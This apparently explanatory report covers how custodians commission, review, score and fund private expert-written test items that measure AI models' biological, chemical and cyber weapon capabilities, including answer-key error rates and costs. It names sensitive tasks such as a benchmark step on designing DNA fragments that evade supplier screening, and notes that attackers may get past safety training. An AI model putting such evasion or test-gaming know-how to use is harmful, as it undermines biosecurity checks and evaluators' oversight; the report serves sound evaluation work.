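# Maintaining a supply of secure, expert-written test questions for dangerous AI capabilities

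## What are held-out dangerous-capability questions, and why do they need replacing?

Held-out dangerous-capability questions are test questions, written by specialists and kept private by testers, that measure whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. Most of them concern biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators put these questions to new models before release. The questions lose their value over time, even when nobody leaks them, so specialists have to keep writing new ones.

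In this report, an *item* is one test question or task together with its answer key or scoring guide. An *item bank* is the whole stock of usable items from which testers assemble a test, and its *custodian* is the body that holds the bank and decides who may use it. A *held-out item* is one that the custodian keeps from the public and out of model training, so that it measures ability on unseen material. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, and its results inform decisions about release and safeguards. The *developer* is the company that trains the model under test.

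Here is a harmless invented item in a common format:

> A baker's sourdough loaf has a dense, gummy crumb with a few large holes under the crust. The starter had doubled in four hours, and the dough then fermented for three hours at 17 °C. Which of these statements are correct?
>
> A. The dough fermented too briefly for that temperature.
> B. The starter was inactive.
> C. A warmer or longer fermentation would probably open the crumb.
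> D. The baker should use less starter next time.
>
> The correct answers are A and C. Selecting exactly these two scores one point, and any other selection scores none.

The all-or-nothing rule makes guessing nearly useless. Four statements allow 15 selections, so a random pick succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary four-option question with one right answer. Ten statements allow 1,023 selections. The same item could take a free-text answer, with a scoring guide that requires the answer to link the short fermentation to the cool kitchen and gives no credit if the answer attributes the problem to the starter. Both forms test troubleshooting knowledge that bakers mostly pick up by baking. Virologists have similar knowledge, and the best-known biological test is designed to measure it.

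### What the score decides

Developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or hold back a release. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type. In its 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. Because of the CB-1 status, Anthropic applies real-time filters to conversations, controls who may bypass them, and secures the model against theft.

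Expert-written questions are one of several inputs. For CB-1, Anthropic ran a multimodal virology test, two long virology tasks and a DNA-design task, and had specialists probe the model by hand. The CB-2 judgment relies more on people, and MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for that judgment, highlighted this reliance on human-intensive evaluations.

Amazon also ties release to thresholds. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) combined automated tests with studies of human users and concluded that the model fell below all the thresholds. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to ask whether a new model adds risk beyond similar models already in circulation.

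Government institutes also need scores so they can warn a developer and their own government while there is still time to change the safeguards. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this work. In testimony, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to give CAISI the resources to track the biological benefits and risks of AI with benchmarks and evaluations.

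A falsely low score can lead to the release of a dangerous model with too few safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A model with safety training may refuse a question, and many scorers count a refusal as a wrong answer, although an attacker who gets round the training may still reach the knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release in April 2026, reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had refused over 90% of one pathogen test but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. Anthropic deals with this by running refusal-prone tests on an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards. Formatting can also lower scores. Some models that the company Reflection AI tested copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the testers removed it because the grading software would otherwise have treated clear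 answers as missing.

A falsely high score leads a developer to restrict a model that did not need it, which harms legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, limits access to Mythos 5.1's abilities in dual-use biology, meaning research that can serve both medicine and weapons. If such a restriction were mistaken, it would shut out vaccine researchers needlessly. Less obviously, inflated scores also distort comparisons between models. If an older model's score is too high, a new model that is more dangerous looks no different. A faulty answer key, by contrast, may lower every model's score about equally and leave their ranking roughly intact.

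These errors matter most when a model is near a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold then in use, and it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). For Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called its finding on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models.

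### The sets in use in 2026

SecureBio is the custodian of most of the documented biological items. Each item in its Virology Capabilities Test, built with the Center for AI Safety, describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture of the result, and the test-taker must find the cause or choose the next step. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the first version had 322 items, 221 of them with images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the second version, which SecureBio released on 24 July 2026. It has 279 items, 172 with images and 107 in text only. The number of text-only items rose by six while the total fell by 43, so SecureBio did more than delete items.

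Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% on the full first version, and Reflection AI's Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of the second. These scores come from different items, so they don't show whether the two models are equally able.

The table lists this set and the others that recent model reports describe in enough detail to compare.

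| Set | Subject | Size | Format | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, second version | Practical virology | 279 items | Select every correct statement | Private |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with high-concern pathogens | 100 items | Select every correct statement | Private |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 200 items | Select every correct statement | Private |
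| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 96 items in 46 scenarios | Free text, graded against a guide | Shared with testers |
| ABC-Bench | DNA design and laboratory automation | 3 tasks, up to 10 variants each | Agent with software tools | Shared with developers; one prompt unpublished |
| Irregular's challenges | Offensive cyber skills | 50 challenges | Agent must recover a secret string | Private |
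| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry items | One correct option in four | Public |

Developers can usually see the items in a "private" test set. SecureBio has offered its first virology set free, on request, to developers, universities, research bodies and government agencies with a record of work in biosecurity or AI safety. Reflection AI ran the SecureBio sets on its own systems. For the GPT-5.5 test, SecureBio's staff instead questioned the model through a connection that OpenAI opened for eight days.

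Human specialists do poorly on these tests, which is part of why developers want them. The *expert baseline* is the score that specialists reach on the same items under stated conditions. It is 21.1% for the text-only part of the second virology set. SecureBio reports baselines of 31% for the pathogen test and 33% for the molecular biology test, but the biologists behind those two figures answered only questions matched to their own expertise, so taking the whole test is a somewhat different task for a model.

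The sets are also small, which makes their scores imprecise. When Meta ran the 100-item pathogen test on four models, the 95% confidence intervals extended roughly eight or nine percentage points either side of the score. On the 200-item molecular biology test, they extended about six or seven. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore mean very little.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can run code and use software tools, on three steps of a possible path to a hazardous DNA sequence. In Fragment Design, the agent must design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a target sequence. In Screening Evasion, it must design pieces that DNA suppliers' screening methods would not recognise. In Liquid Handling Robot, it must write code that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. A program checks the work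 against fixed criteria and can give partial credit, which keeps scoring quick and repeatable.

Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming, had up to five hours for each task. They averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every model beat the median expert on the tasks it did not refuse. Like Liu and colleagues, I would not treat this as clear evidence that the models are better than biologists at this work, because the format turned each task into a coding problem. A specialist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, and some of the human errors were programming errors.

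An item includes its scoring guide, so changing the guide changes the item. Reflection AI gave no partial credit on Fragment Design and had a jury of three language models grade Screening Evasion. Its percentages do not correspond to the published ones, even though the tasks have the same names. Anthropic plans to drop the screening task from future system cards.

For cyber capabilities, Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations, supplied Reflection AI with 40 challenges that each test a single skill and 10 long ones that combine reconnaissance, finding a weakness and exploiting it. The model gets credit only for recovering the exact string hidden in the target system. Irregular has not published the challenges, and Reflection AI concludes from this that the model cannot have memorised the solutions. That conclusion holds only as long as nobody who has handled the challenges passes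 them on.

Chemistry has the least coverage. Reflection AI's chemical assessment relied on the public WMDP items and an outside evaluation. Amazon had a set of expert-written prompts based on images of 105 chemicals. That set mixes tests of whether the model answers safe questions correctly with tests of whether it refuses dangerous ones, and refusals reveal little about what the model knows.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed a model for writing and reasoning about computer code, which Meta intended to release with open weights. The report divided its chemical and biological tests into three tiers.

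- *Public* tests are available to anyone. WMDP is in this tier, as are LAB-Bench and BioLP-Bench, which test biology research skills and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols.
- *Private dual-use* tests cover abilities that serve ordinary research but could also help someone make a harmful agent. Meta put the virology and molecular biology tests here.
- *Private high-risk* tests cover work that maps directly onto harmful agents, or onto deliberate stand-ins for them. This tier holds the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and two sets that Meta developed with Frontier Design Group and outside experts.

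Meta's own sets show how to write high-risk questions without giving instructions for an attack. The experts listed the laboratory work that an attack would require, then wrote questions about doing that work with *proxy agents*, organisms with similar properties but less potential for harm. One set has 300 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge, and the other has 400 questions drawn from 60 protocols for 15 proxy agents. Evaluators must then infer a model's skill with the dangerous agents from its skill with the proxies.

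The tiers also separate two reasons for secrecy that people often confuse. All private items need protection so that their scores stay meaningful. A high-risk item may also need protection because the question or its scoring guide could help an attacker. Liu and colleagues left the Screening Evasion prompt out of their paper to limit the risk of misuse. So a custodian cannot publish every item that is no longer useful for testing, as an exam board might publish last year's exam.

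Meta found that its model did no better than comparable open models on the chemical and biological tests, and rated the risk "moderate", the level at which it was willing to release the model. To test cyber skills, Meta also wrote 12 private templates, each of which can generate several challenges with different memory layouts. Templates provide more test questions, but a model that has learned the underlying trick may solve every variant.

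### How items wear out

An item can leak into a model's training data, or onto a web page that the model finds during the test. This is called *contamination*, and a careless upload can cause it as easily as cheating can. The model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out, which makes its score too high. The custodian needs a new item of similar content and difficulty, and a way to know which older scores to distrust.

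Even a question that has never leaked stops being useful once every strong model answers it correctly. A test is *saturated* when the best models' scores are so high and so similar that the test can't be used to distinguish them. The scores may be accurate, but evaluators can't use them to tell whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last. Replacement questions then have to be harder or test a different kind of work.

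*Items prove wrong or irrelevant.* The experts may have agreed on a mistaken answer, or worded a statement so that two readings are defensible. A model can then be marked wrong for a correct or defensible answer, which makes its score too low. Other items are sound when written but become outdated as laboratory methods or software change, or as analysts revise their view of which steps would hold an attacker back. Some of these need only a corrected answer key. If an item tests an ability that no longer matters to the threat, the custodian has to retire it and commission a new one on an ability that does.

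## How is an expert-written question commissioned and checked?

A question about a dangerous capability starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would have to take and where they would get stuck. A specialist writes the question about one of those sticking points. Other specialists answer it and look for faults, and testers try it on current models before it enters the question bank.

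The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, has published an unusually detailed account of this work. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the institute's staff built sets of open-ended questions, which models answer in roughly 100 to 400 words. It dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute and the models it tested were much weaker. Item sets from 2025 and 2026 show some of the changes since then.

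### Deciding what to ask

The *blueprint* sets out which abilities a question set must cover and how many questions each ability gets. In principle it follows from the threat model, but the institute's staff developed the two together. They wrote questions in areas that looked important, used the results to add detail to the threat model, and then regrouped and extended the sets.

In their account of ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recommend threat models that draw on past attempts at bioterrorism and on abilities that new technology could bring. They also recommend tasks that match successive steps on one path to harm. Testers can use results on such a set to estimate whether a model could help with the whole path, which they can't do with unconnected hard questions.

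Writers tend to write about what they know, so a set can end up with many items on one kind of pathogen and none on another. *BioTIER* (2026) addresses this problem in its set of 542 prompts, which test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer legitimate ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote a first batch. The team then analysed which themes, types of agent and styles of prompt it covered, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill the gaps.

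### Writers and drafts

Questions about laboratory work need writers with bench experience as well as a doctorate, because people mostly learn these skills by doing the work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built one such question set, TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI asked specialists with doctorates to write out protocols (step-by-step laboratory procedures) that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. If a publication had inspired a protocol, several of its steps had to differ from the published version. For each protocol, the specialist wrote three short-answer questions, each of which introduced a mistake into one step and described how the experiment turned out. The mistakes concerned physical technique, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample.

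This protects well against models that have memorised the literature. It also means the writer may be the only person who has run that exact procedure, so a reviewer can judge whether the answer is plausible but can't look it up.

The institute checked each draft against four criteria. The question should matter to a threat model, be written from a realistic user's point of view, give enough guidance to allow a correct answer, and be hard to answer from memory or with a simple internet search. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that drafts often failed the second criterion because specialists wrote questions that read like exam questions. The sourdough question in the previous section has this fault because it supplies the key facts, including the fermentation time, the temperature and the behaviour of the starter. A novice would probably say only that the loaf came out gummy and ask what went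 wrong.

Newer sets move further from the exam format. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) presents 750 expert-written tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, and argues that most biology benchmarks test narrow knowledge while real research is often ambiguous. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents. Most of the tasks come with sequence files, protocols or datasets that the agent has to inspect. Each of the 61 routine tasks also cites a published work in which the task would have been relevant, so a reviewer can check the task against something other than the writer's judgment.

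### The scoring guide

Writers draft the scoring guide alongside the question, because a mismatch between the two produces wrong grades. If the guide requires two of five possible points, the question has to ask for two. If the guide contains background the question didn't ask for, an automatic grader may mark down a short, correct answer.

The institute's guides define correct, partially correct and incorrect answers. Partial credit shows that a model is getting close before it starts to answer correctly. The institute's example instructions for the grader also include a separate grade for refusals, which helps because many scorers count a refusal as ignorance. Under these instructions, the grader treats the guide as exhaustive and accepts synonyms.

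Some question sets avoid the need to judge prose. In one format of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the agent must accept or refuse a task and choose its reasons from a fixed list. A program then compares these reasons with the ones a human reviewer assigned. This limits writers to questions whose answers fit the format.

### Independent review

At the institute, people, AI systems or both answered each draft question, and staff then revised the question and the guide. This usually took two or three rounds. Answers that were hard to grade were a sign that the guide needed work. With the sourdough question, for instance, a baker might object that underbaking can also cause a gummy crumb. The writer could then rule this out by adding that the centre of the loaf had reached 97 °C.

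In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a public set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its design influenced much of the later work. A specialist wrote each question. A second specialist in the same field answered it and commented, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it, spending more than half an hour on average. They could use the web freely but not AI assistants. The specialists scored 65% and the outsiders 34%.

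If specialists independently reach the answer in the key, it is probably right, and if outsiders with a search engine fail, the question probably needs expertise. A question that everybody misses may be very hard or may be wrong, and GPQA's strictest subset left such questions out. The specialists' check is imperfect, since they answered only 65% of the questions in their own fields correctly, though some of their errors were slips that they recognised afterwards.

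Reviews in 2025 and 2026 have been similar. *BioTIER* required three rounds of review and unanimous or consensus approval of each prompt. For TroubleshootingBench, the specialists checked one another's work, and OpenAI then filtered by hand. OpenAI received more than 100 protocols and kept 52, with three questions each, for a total of 156. The *acceptance rate*, the share of drafted items that pass review and enter the bank, was therefore at most about half.

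### Search checks and trials on models

Models can now do some of the searching needed to check whether a question's answer is easy to find. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions. Its rules exclude material on weapons of mass destruction, so it isn't a dangerous-capability test, but its makers used many of the same methods and outsiders have audited it heavily. The makers, who include the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool. Staff examined each of these by hand and removed any whose answer was easy to find. A custodian of secret items has to be more careful with this check because the queries go to a search provider.

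The makers also used models to screen for difficulty. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model in a panel that included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors, attracted by prizes and co-authorship, made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers, who cut them to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

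Exam boards try out new questions on human candidates for a similar purpose, but they don't normally require that everyone fail. Requiring that current models fail every question is questionable for a dangerous-capability test. If an attacker needs certain knowledge, the test should include a question on it even if current models already have that knowledge. Screening out such questions makes the set harder but less representative of the threat.

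Testers then need some questions for tuning how they prompt the model. The institute's staff divided their questions into three groups: one to supply worked examples for the prompt, one to choose the best prompting techniques and tools, and one to produce the final score. This stops testers from tailoring their techniques to the questions they score, but the questions in the first two groups never count toward a reported result. For the final score, staff typically collected five answers to each question and averaged the grades, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

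### Setting the expert baseline

OpenAI recruited 12 independent specialists to set the baseline for TroubleshootingBench. All had doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and at least a year of laboratory experience. They answered one question from each of the 52 protocols, and OpenAI took the 80th percentile of their scores as its threshold. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so the threshold depends heavily on two or three of them.

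Baselines also differ in how they are calculated. OpenAI built a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 80% baseline is the score from taking the specialists' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually right more often than a typical member's, so a model that scores below this baseline may still outscore most of the specialists.

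Baseline participants also need to be checked. Liu and colleagues examined the CVs of the biologists who attempted ABC-Bench and told them not to use AI. They enforced this by using screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork and comparing the submissions with models' answers. The work took 175 hours and produced between 9 and 13 usable submissions per task.

The institute learned that the way participants are paid can distort a baseline. When participants earned a fee for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some responded to hard questions by typing a short wrong answer and moving on. For large experiments, staff began asking colleagues how they would earn the money without doing the work. They also agreed with the officials who would read the results on what type of participant to use. Specialists with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do,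 while novices with little time are closer to an ordinary user without AI.

Even a well-run baseline doesn't show whether success on the item means success in a laboratory. Liu and colleagues checked this for their robot task. In three experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a laboratory robot while a person relayed error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly each time. The model had done worse in simulation, possibly because it didn't always test its code there. The item therefore seems to have understated the model's ability in this case.

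### Calibrating the automatic grader

Specialists can't read thousands of long answers for every new model, so the institute had a language model grade them. To decide whether to trust it, staff compared its grades with those of specialists using *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.8, the graders disagree one-fifth as much as chance would predict. The measure can also account for the order of the grades, so that grading a correct answer "incorrect" counts as a bigger disagreement than grading it "partially correct". On finished sets, the institute typically saw values from 0.75 to 0.90, depending on whose answers the grader was marking. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends at least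 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions down to about 0.67, so the values at the lower end of the institute's range support only tentative conclusions.

An automatic grader that agrees well with specialists on one model's answers won't necessarily do so on the next model's. When a system was much more capable than earlier ones, or came from a new family, specialists typically graded 50 of its answers for each question set. Staff compared these grades with the automatic ones, and checked whether the grader marked answers from some models, or from people, more leniently. They hadn't found graders favouring their own output.

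Comparing a grader with specialists on fifty answers can show that it is broken, but not that it is slightly inaccurate. If they agree on 45 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Asking the grader to reason step by step and showing it examples improved it most. Repeating each grading and taking the most common result helped less, with little gain beyond ten repeats.

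Uncalibrated graders can badly distort scores. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the apparent failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on several public benchmarks. On PHYBench, the grading software gave zero to a correct formula because the answer key had it in a different but equivalent form. After the physicists corrected the grading and removed 13 flawed questions out of 100, the model's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

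### How often are the keys wrong?

Humanity's Last Exam went through a large review, but its reviewers didn't have to verify each solution in full. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory that builds AI research agents, later used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set.

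The exam's makers responded with lower figures. In their own audit, students from leading US universities solved samples of 200 questions, and expert disagreement was 15.4% for the whole public set and about 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question that even one reviewer disputed raised the subset's figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The makers argued that reviewers working alone miss things, such as a decades-old paper that settles the answer. They added that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which no literature search can confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

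The point about lone reviewers is good and probably explains much of the gap, but even 18% is more than one question in six. The point about unpublished experiments is a weaker defence, because testers have little reason to rely on an answer that nobody can check, even if it is right. This matters particularly for biosecurity sets, because they deliberately seek out unwritten laboratory knowledge.

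Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions more thoroughly in *HLE-Verified* and found more problems. They used outside specialists, repeated attempts by AI models and a final expert judgement. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of repairs overstates the number of wrong answer keys, since some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. Where the repairs changed the wording or the key, seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions and between 43% and 52% on the repaired versions.

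In their breakdown by subject, more than 92% of the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check had sound wording, but 38% had an invalid answer. Reviewers who mainly polish the wording would miss most of these faults.

Ansari and colleagues kept 116 of the 202 physics questions in the same exam, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model averaged about 95 correct answers before the review and 91 after it. Almost all of the improvement came from removing questions.

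A small question bank written by carefully chosen experts may well have fewer errors than Humanity's Last Exam, which had nearly 1,000 contributors, but the bank's custodian would still need to measure the error rate. If an audit of 200 randomly selected questions found 15% faulty, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

### Why harder sets collect wrong keys

Part of the problem is the rule that current models must fail a question before it is accepted. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard, or because the model's answer is right and the answer key is wrong, and the rule lets both kinds of question through.

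Suppose that specialists draft 1,000 questions and that 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong answer keys. Current models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so a screen that removes questions the models solve discards 760 and keeps 190. If models never match a wrong key, the screen also keeps all 50 faulty questions. The retained set has 240 questions, so screening alone has raised the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

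In general, if *w* is the share of drafts with wrong keys and *s* is the share of sound items that models solve, the share of wrong items in the retained set is:

*w* ÷ [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)]

| Wrong keys among drafts | Models solve 50% of sound items | Models solve 80% | Models solve 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer sound items pass the screen while the faulty ones still do. Assuming that models never match a wrong key somewhat overstates the effect, since a model may match one by chance or by sharing the writer's misconception. If models matched a quarter of the wrong keys, the 21% would fall to about 16%. A review that caught half of the wrong keys before the screen would lower the 21% to about 12%.

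Medical exam questions provide some direct evidence of the effect. *From Small to Large* (2026) had an AI auditor judge the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing how twelve other models had answered them. The auditor faulted the key for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%), and for 59 of the 94 questions where no model gave the keyed answer and at least eight gave the same other answer (63%). The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, was also a language model and could share the other models' mistakes, so clinicians still need to settle these cases.

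Agreement among models is therefore an easy way to decide which answer keys a specialist should recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, used a simple version of this method. Its team checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in one high-school exam and none in two other exams. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

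But a custodian who rechecks only the failures will push scores upward. If the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, its answer is marked correct and nobody rechecks the question. For most of their physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt had failed, so their corrections could hardly lower a score. The medical audit also checked 60 random questions that all twelve models had solved, which is a sensible practice to copy.

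### What secrecy costs in quality

Outsiders could find the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it. Its makers paid for reports of errors after release, and they have announced a version they will keep correcting and extending. A secret question gets no such help from outsiders. Perhaps a dozen people ever read it, and each additional reader could leak it.

CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, was hard to check because some of the material was unavailable. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so they had to derive their own, and they had enough people and expertise to do this for only 56 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 under their grading, with the wording unchanged. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation,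 but they couldn't trace it answer by answer because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its judgement on each challenge.

If a biosecurity test understated a model's ability by that much, the developer might not notice or might not object. A company has good reason to complain when a wrong answer key lowers its model's score on an ordinary benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test the lower score makes the model look safer, and the company can release it with fewer restrictions. The custodian therefore can't count on developers to complain, and has to pay independent specialists to solve the items without seeing the keys.

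## What does a question cost, and who pays for it?

An expert-written question can cost from about $50 to more than $10,000. The price depends on how hard the question is, how many people check it and which parts of the work are included. Most published prices cover only one part, such as a prize for the writer or pay for the people who set the human baseline. No custodian appears to have published the full cost of a secret biosecurity question.

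### Published prices

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA's specialists earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, it estimates that hiring a specialist to answer one GPQA question would cost $58, allowing 35 minutes per question and assuming that the specialist nearly always answers correctly. GPQA's specialists scored 65%, which would raise the cost of a correct answer to about $90 ($58 ÷ 0.65).

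WMDP, the public set of hazardous-knowledge questions, was much cheaper per item. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that it cost over $200,000 to develop 4,157 four-option questions, or at least $48 each. At $100 an hour, $48 would pay for 29 minutes of work, split between the writer and at least two checkers from different organisations. Either the questions were quick to write, or the total leaves out time that contributors donated or their employers paid for.

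*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but at least 1,950 of them won no money. The only reward for those was co-authorship of the paper, and the tens of thousands of failed attempts brought neither. A custodian of secret questions about pathogens can't easily copy this approach, because an open call would reveal to strangers which topics the test covers, and a public list of authors would show an attacker whom to approach.

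Measuring how well humans perform on test questions (the baseline) can cost more than writing them. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from real jobs, cost "likely millions of dollars". Epoch AI assumes seven hours of expert time per task at $75 an hour, so measuring human performance alone would cost $525 per task, or about $700,000 in total. That excludes the cost of construction, administration and several rounds of review.

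For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues paid biologists $200 for each task they finished. Someone who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, well below GPQA's rate. Each of the three tasks had 9 to 13 usable submissions, so the baseline cost at least $1,800 to $2,600 per task.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has no published total cost. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI offered participants in its *FrontierMath competition* $150 for 4.5 hours, about $33 an hour, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool. For the hardest tier, it also paid for several dozen mathematicians to travel to a two-day meeting to finish the problems. A fee per problem would not include the costs of the baseline or the meeting.

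### The cost of one accepted item

The table adds up the cost of one short biosecurity question in a bank of 300. The low case is a select-all question that specialists can write and check quickly. The high case is a free-text question about unpublished laboratory experience, with a large baseline and strict security.

| Cost | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's hourly rate | $75 | $150 | Low: Epoch AI's rate for GDPval. High: assumption, GPQA's rate plus half |
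| Writing the item | 2 hours, $150 | 8 hours, $1,200 | Assumption |
| Reviewing it | 1 hour, $75 | 4 hours, $600 | Assumption |
| Rejected drafts | 1 draft, $225 | 4 drafts, $7,200 | Acceptance rates of TroubleshootingBench and Humanity's Last Exam |
| Expert baseline | 4 people, 2 hours in all, $150 | 12 people, 12 hours in all, $1,800 | High head count from TroubleshootingBench; the rest is assumption |
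| Grader calibration | None | 1 hour, $150 | Assumption |
| Vetting and secure handling | $100 | $1,000 | Assumption: $30,000 or $300,000 for the whole bank |
| **Total** | **$700** | **$11,950** | |

TroubleshootingBench accepted about half of its questions, and Humanity's Last Exam accepted roughly one in five of the submissions that reached human reviewers. The table includes the full cost of writing and reviewing every rejected draft, so it overstates the cost if reviewers can discard weak drafts early.

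The writer's pay for the accepted item is about a fifth of the total in the low case and a tenth in the high case. A custodian who budgets only for this pay will run out of money long before the bank is full. Rejected drafts are the largest cost in both cases. In the high case, raising the acceptance rate from one in five to one in two would reduce the total to $6,550, saving about as much as halving everyone's pay. The custodian might achieve this by having a reviewer approve an outline before the writer starts.

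On these figures, a bank of 300 items would cost about $0.2 million to $3.6 million. This range is at least consistent with "likely millions" for GDPval, which has more than four times as many tasks. WMDP's $48 per question is far below the low case, mainly because it pays for so little expert time.

Repairing faulty questions would add to these totals. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that fixed or removed the 42% of problems found to have errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. If rechecking took five hours per problem at $100 an hour, checking all 350 original problems would cost $175,000. A biosecurity custodian should probably budget for a second full check.

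### Do replacements get more expensive as models improve?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacement items will become more and more expensive and that private organisations will pay for too few of them. In their model, the value of an item is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the item's difficulty and *c* is the capability of the best models, measured on the same scale. The function φ peaks when the two are equal and falls on either side, because an item that every model solves, or that none solves, can't separate the models. The last term, *z*, is the item's exposure and runs from 0 to 1. Esposito and Zhang use the word broadly: *z* rises if the item leaks, if close variants become public or if developers train for the test's format.

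Suppose φ peaks at 1, so a fresh item at the frontier has a value of 1. If its exposure rises to 0.4, its value falls to 0.6. If models also improve until φ is 0.5, its value falls to 0.3.

The test's validity, *B*, is the weighted sum of these values. Random error in a score is proportional to 1/*B*, so halving the validity doubles the error.

The model also assumes that each further step in difficulty adds more to an item's cost than the last. Useful items have to be near the frontier of AI capability, so replacement costs rise faster than capability. It also assumes that a private producer receives only a fraction, α, of a valid test's value to society. The producer therefore stops investing when its share of the benefit no longer covers the cost, even though society would gain from further investment.

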